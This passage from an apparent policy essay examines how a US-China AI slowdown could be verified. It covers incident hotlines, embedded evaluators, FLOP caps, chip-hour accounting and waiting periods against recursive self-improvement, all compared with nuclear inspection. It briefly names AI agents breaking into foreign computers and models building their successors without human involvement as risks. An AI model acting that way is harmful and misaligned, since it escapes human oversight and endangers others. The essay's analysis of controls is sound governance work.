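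After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The White House document did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would call for its use, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab 48 (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

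Even a hotline between the US and China needs institutions behind it. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff. One likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. The Asia Society paper warns that an endorsement by two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models and follow up.

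Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. According to AP, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might reassure American officials or investors, but Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on one hired by an American company under an accord with the American government.

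The table fits the warning, since no worldwide body holds the two functions that would most constrain the leading states. But it is weak evidence, because most of these arrangements are very new and no international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, so a verifier would have nothing to verify. Proposals for such a limit are a better test, since their supporters have had to consider how to verify it.

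### Who would verify a slowdown?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, had endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the letter urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. If one company slowed down alone, its competitors would overtake it.

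Fortune (2026) reports that a slowdown in AI development would need a way to confirm that it was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories want governments to coordinate internationally on tools for doing this. A government could pay for such tools without deciding who would use them, much as members of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) test detectors for an inspectorate that does not exist.

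Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific about the verifier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. They check whether it follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei names METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, as an example.
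2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law now prevents such agreements.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Amodei calls the first step the key to making any commitment verifiable and compares it to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic adopted it without waiting for others. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". When he summarizes the third step, he names no verifier and mentions only "the challenges of verifying compliance".

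Embedded evaluators would see far more than New START's inspectors, who had 15 minutes to look at covered warheads. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict them or send them away, as South Africa could have done with the IAEA's weapon investigators. Amodei therefore wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory for other companies. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day might also come to trust them too much. Britain and Norway noticed this danger after only a few days of role-play.

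In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit, in the form of a waiting period, to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

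Anthropic proposed in June that a US government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had written at length about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. In September, a group of American state legislators asked AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, provided that third parties could verify it independently (New York State Assembly, 2026).

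Several institutions could therefore check companies, but no institution has the job of assuring one government that another's companies are keeping to the limit.

### How to check a limit on training

The amount of computing a developer uses to train a model is easier to define than the model's abilities. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training with FLOP thresholds and track AI chips to verify compliance.

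Suppose an agreement banned any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure that Anthropic's June proposal uses to decide which developers it covers. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A data centre with 10,000 chips would then reach the limit in

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

An inspector who has counted the chips therefore knows that this data centre could be used to break the agreement within a month, but not whether it has been, because the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions. A chip count puts an upper bound on what the chips could have been used for, just as missile counts under START I put an upper bound on the number of warheads.

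The 2024 study *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting violations into three groups: those that work from outside the country being checked, those that need its permission, and those that depend on rules for the hardware.

From outside, a government can look for large data centres in satellite images, follow chips through customs and financial records, and estimate how much electricity a site uses. Electricity records were useful in South Africa because the enrichment plant made only one kind of product. An observer can tell from a data centre's electricity use that the chips were busy, but can tell little about what they were calculating.

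With permission to enter, inspectors could draw up a balance much like the one for uranium:

chip-hours available = training + serving customers + other work + idle time

If a developer hides a training run, its declared uses will fall short of its total chip-hours unless it overstates another use. The forbidden run in the example takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. In a country with 10,000 chips, that is almost all the chip-hours available in a month, so the run would be hard to disguise. In a country with a million chips, it is about 1 per cent, so inspectors would need accounts with a smaller margin of error than that.

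Inspectors could also test the training records. The developer would save a copy of the partly trained model at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. A close match would be good evidence that the record for that interval was genuine. Small differences in how chips round numbers can prevent an exact match, so both sides would have to agree on a tolerance, and a dishonest developer could try to hide false records within it.

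The repeat run would also use the developer's data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, so the test would have to run behind an information barrier that showed only "match" or "no match". Both sides would have to trust that barrier, as in the Trilateral Initiative.

Chips could instead record their own location or use and report it automatically. This would reduce the need for visits, but a government would have to trust whoever made the chip. Chinese officials could suspect that an American chip reported more than the agreement allowed, while American officials could suspect that a Chinese chip reported less than the agreement required. Joint design might help, as it did with the British and Norwegian detector, though modern AI chips are far more complicated.

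None of these methods finds undeclared chips. If a country with a million chips hid 1 per cent of them, those 10,000 could complete a forbidden training run every month. The problem would probably grow, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Anthropic expects this too, and proposes reviewing its criteria every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

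### How to check a limit on speed

A waiting period like Amodei's would be harder to verify from a distance than a cap on computing. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model and which models its researchers then used. An embedded evaluator could find this out from internal logs and staff, but a foreign government with satellites could not.

Amodei's third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit, which he models on the US-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that this level needs "a speedometer nobody has built". Satellites can count the missiles that SALT limited, but a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

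The objection is sound as long as the verifier works from outside the companies. Giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees would answer much of it, but China would have to let such evaluators into its companies, and the United States would have to accept evaluators whom China trusted. Neither seems likely soon. Amodei himself wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes the state newspaper China Daily as calling the companies' plan an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance".

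Some researchers want to prepare the methods first. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Existing bodies would then do the preparatory work without any of them becoming an inspectorate. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter amodo, treats the nuclear record as encouraging because verification let rivals cooperate without naive trust. This holds for missile counts, but the record is much less encouraging for warheads, which are harder to count and more secret. A training run is more like a warhead than a missile in both respects.

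### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Secrecy would restrict AI inspections as it restricted nuclear ones. Inspectors with enough access to confirm that a company was obeying a limit might also learn how it trains its models, and a rival could use that knowledge immediately. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies, with commercial secrets added to military ones. The United States and China also have the leading developers, and no other country could force either of them to admit inspectors.

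Private ownership of AI changes the problem in two ways. A government that signs an agreement must first gain control over companies that did not sign it, which is why Triolo starts with domestic reporting rules. But the government can also pass laws that bind those companies, whereas nobody can legislate for a nuclear-armed state. A country could therefore build most of a working inspection system at home before any treaty existed. The large number of employees who signed the July letter also suggests that some would report a violation, though probably only in countries that protect whistleblowers.

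A chain of custody works for a warhead because it is one object in one place. A developer can copy a model's weights in hours and store them anywhere, so a seal on one copy is no evidence about the others. South Africa could destroy its weapons first and prove it later because inspectors could weigh the uranium that remained. A developer that deleted a model would leave nothing similar to measure and could never show that it had kept no copy. An AI agreement would do better to limit chips, which are physical, and training, which takes time, than to require developers to destroy finished models.

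AI has no equivalent of Article VI, because the leading AI states have not promised to negotiate limits on their models. Proposals for such limits need a body to verify them, but no treaty requires the limits while leaving verification unassigned. The nuclear comparison can therefore help governments decide what to settle when they write an agreement, but it doesn't show that they have already evaded one.

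Without that promise, it is also unclear whether the leading states want a limit at all. The New Indian Express column describes a model of a two-country AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. A trusted verifier would help most when both would prefer to pause but fear cheating. It would do little when neither wants to stop, or when the country behind sees the leader's pause as an opportunity.

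Public statements do not show which situation applies. The column quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and in the model a large prize for the winner leaves the least room for agreement. But The Korea Times reported that after the Shenzhen summit he said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

### The case for waiting

There are good reasons to wait for an agreement before naming an international verifier. Nobody knows yet whether the agreement would limit computing power, how fast AI systems improve themselves, or particular uses, and each kind of limit would need different inspectors. If a body hired its staff and wrote its rules around a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold might be irrelevant within a few years.

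Choosing an institution early could also make the agreement harder to reach. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. The United States has so far preferred to deal with China directly. If governments first argued about which institution should do the job, they might never get to negotiating the limit itself. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

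New regulatory powers could also be misused. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They advise against creating any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. They recommend speeding up the development of verification technology instead, because it costs little and is useful only if governments later want an agreement.

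These arguments are persuasive about naming the verifier but not about preparing for verification. The ban treaty's parties may have decades before a nuclear-armed state joins. But Amodei thinks American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so if a serious incident made both governments want a limit, they would have little time to work out how to inspect each other. After six years of work with willing partners, the Trilateral Initiative had still not solved how to authenticate its equipment.

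Much of the preparation can begin before anyone decides who will inspect. Washington and Beijing could each decide which agency answers the incident channel and which one may evaluate models. Researchers from both countries could test whether repeating a training run can confirm the record of it without revealing the model. Governments could also require developers to keep accounts of their chips and training runs. The IAEA was able to test South Africa's account largely because the uranium plant had kept its old operating records. AI developers have no international duty to keep similar records, and an inspector appointed in 2030 could not recreate records that developers did not keep in 2026.
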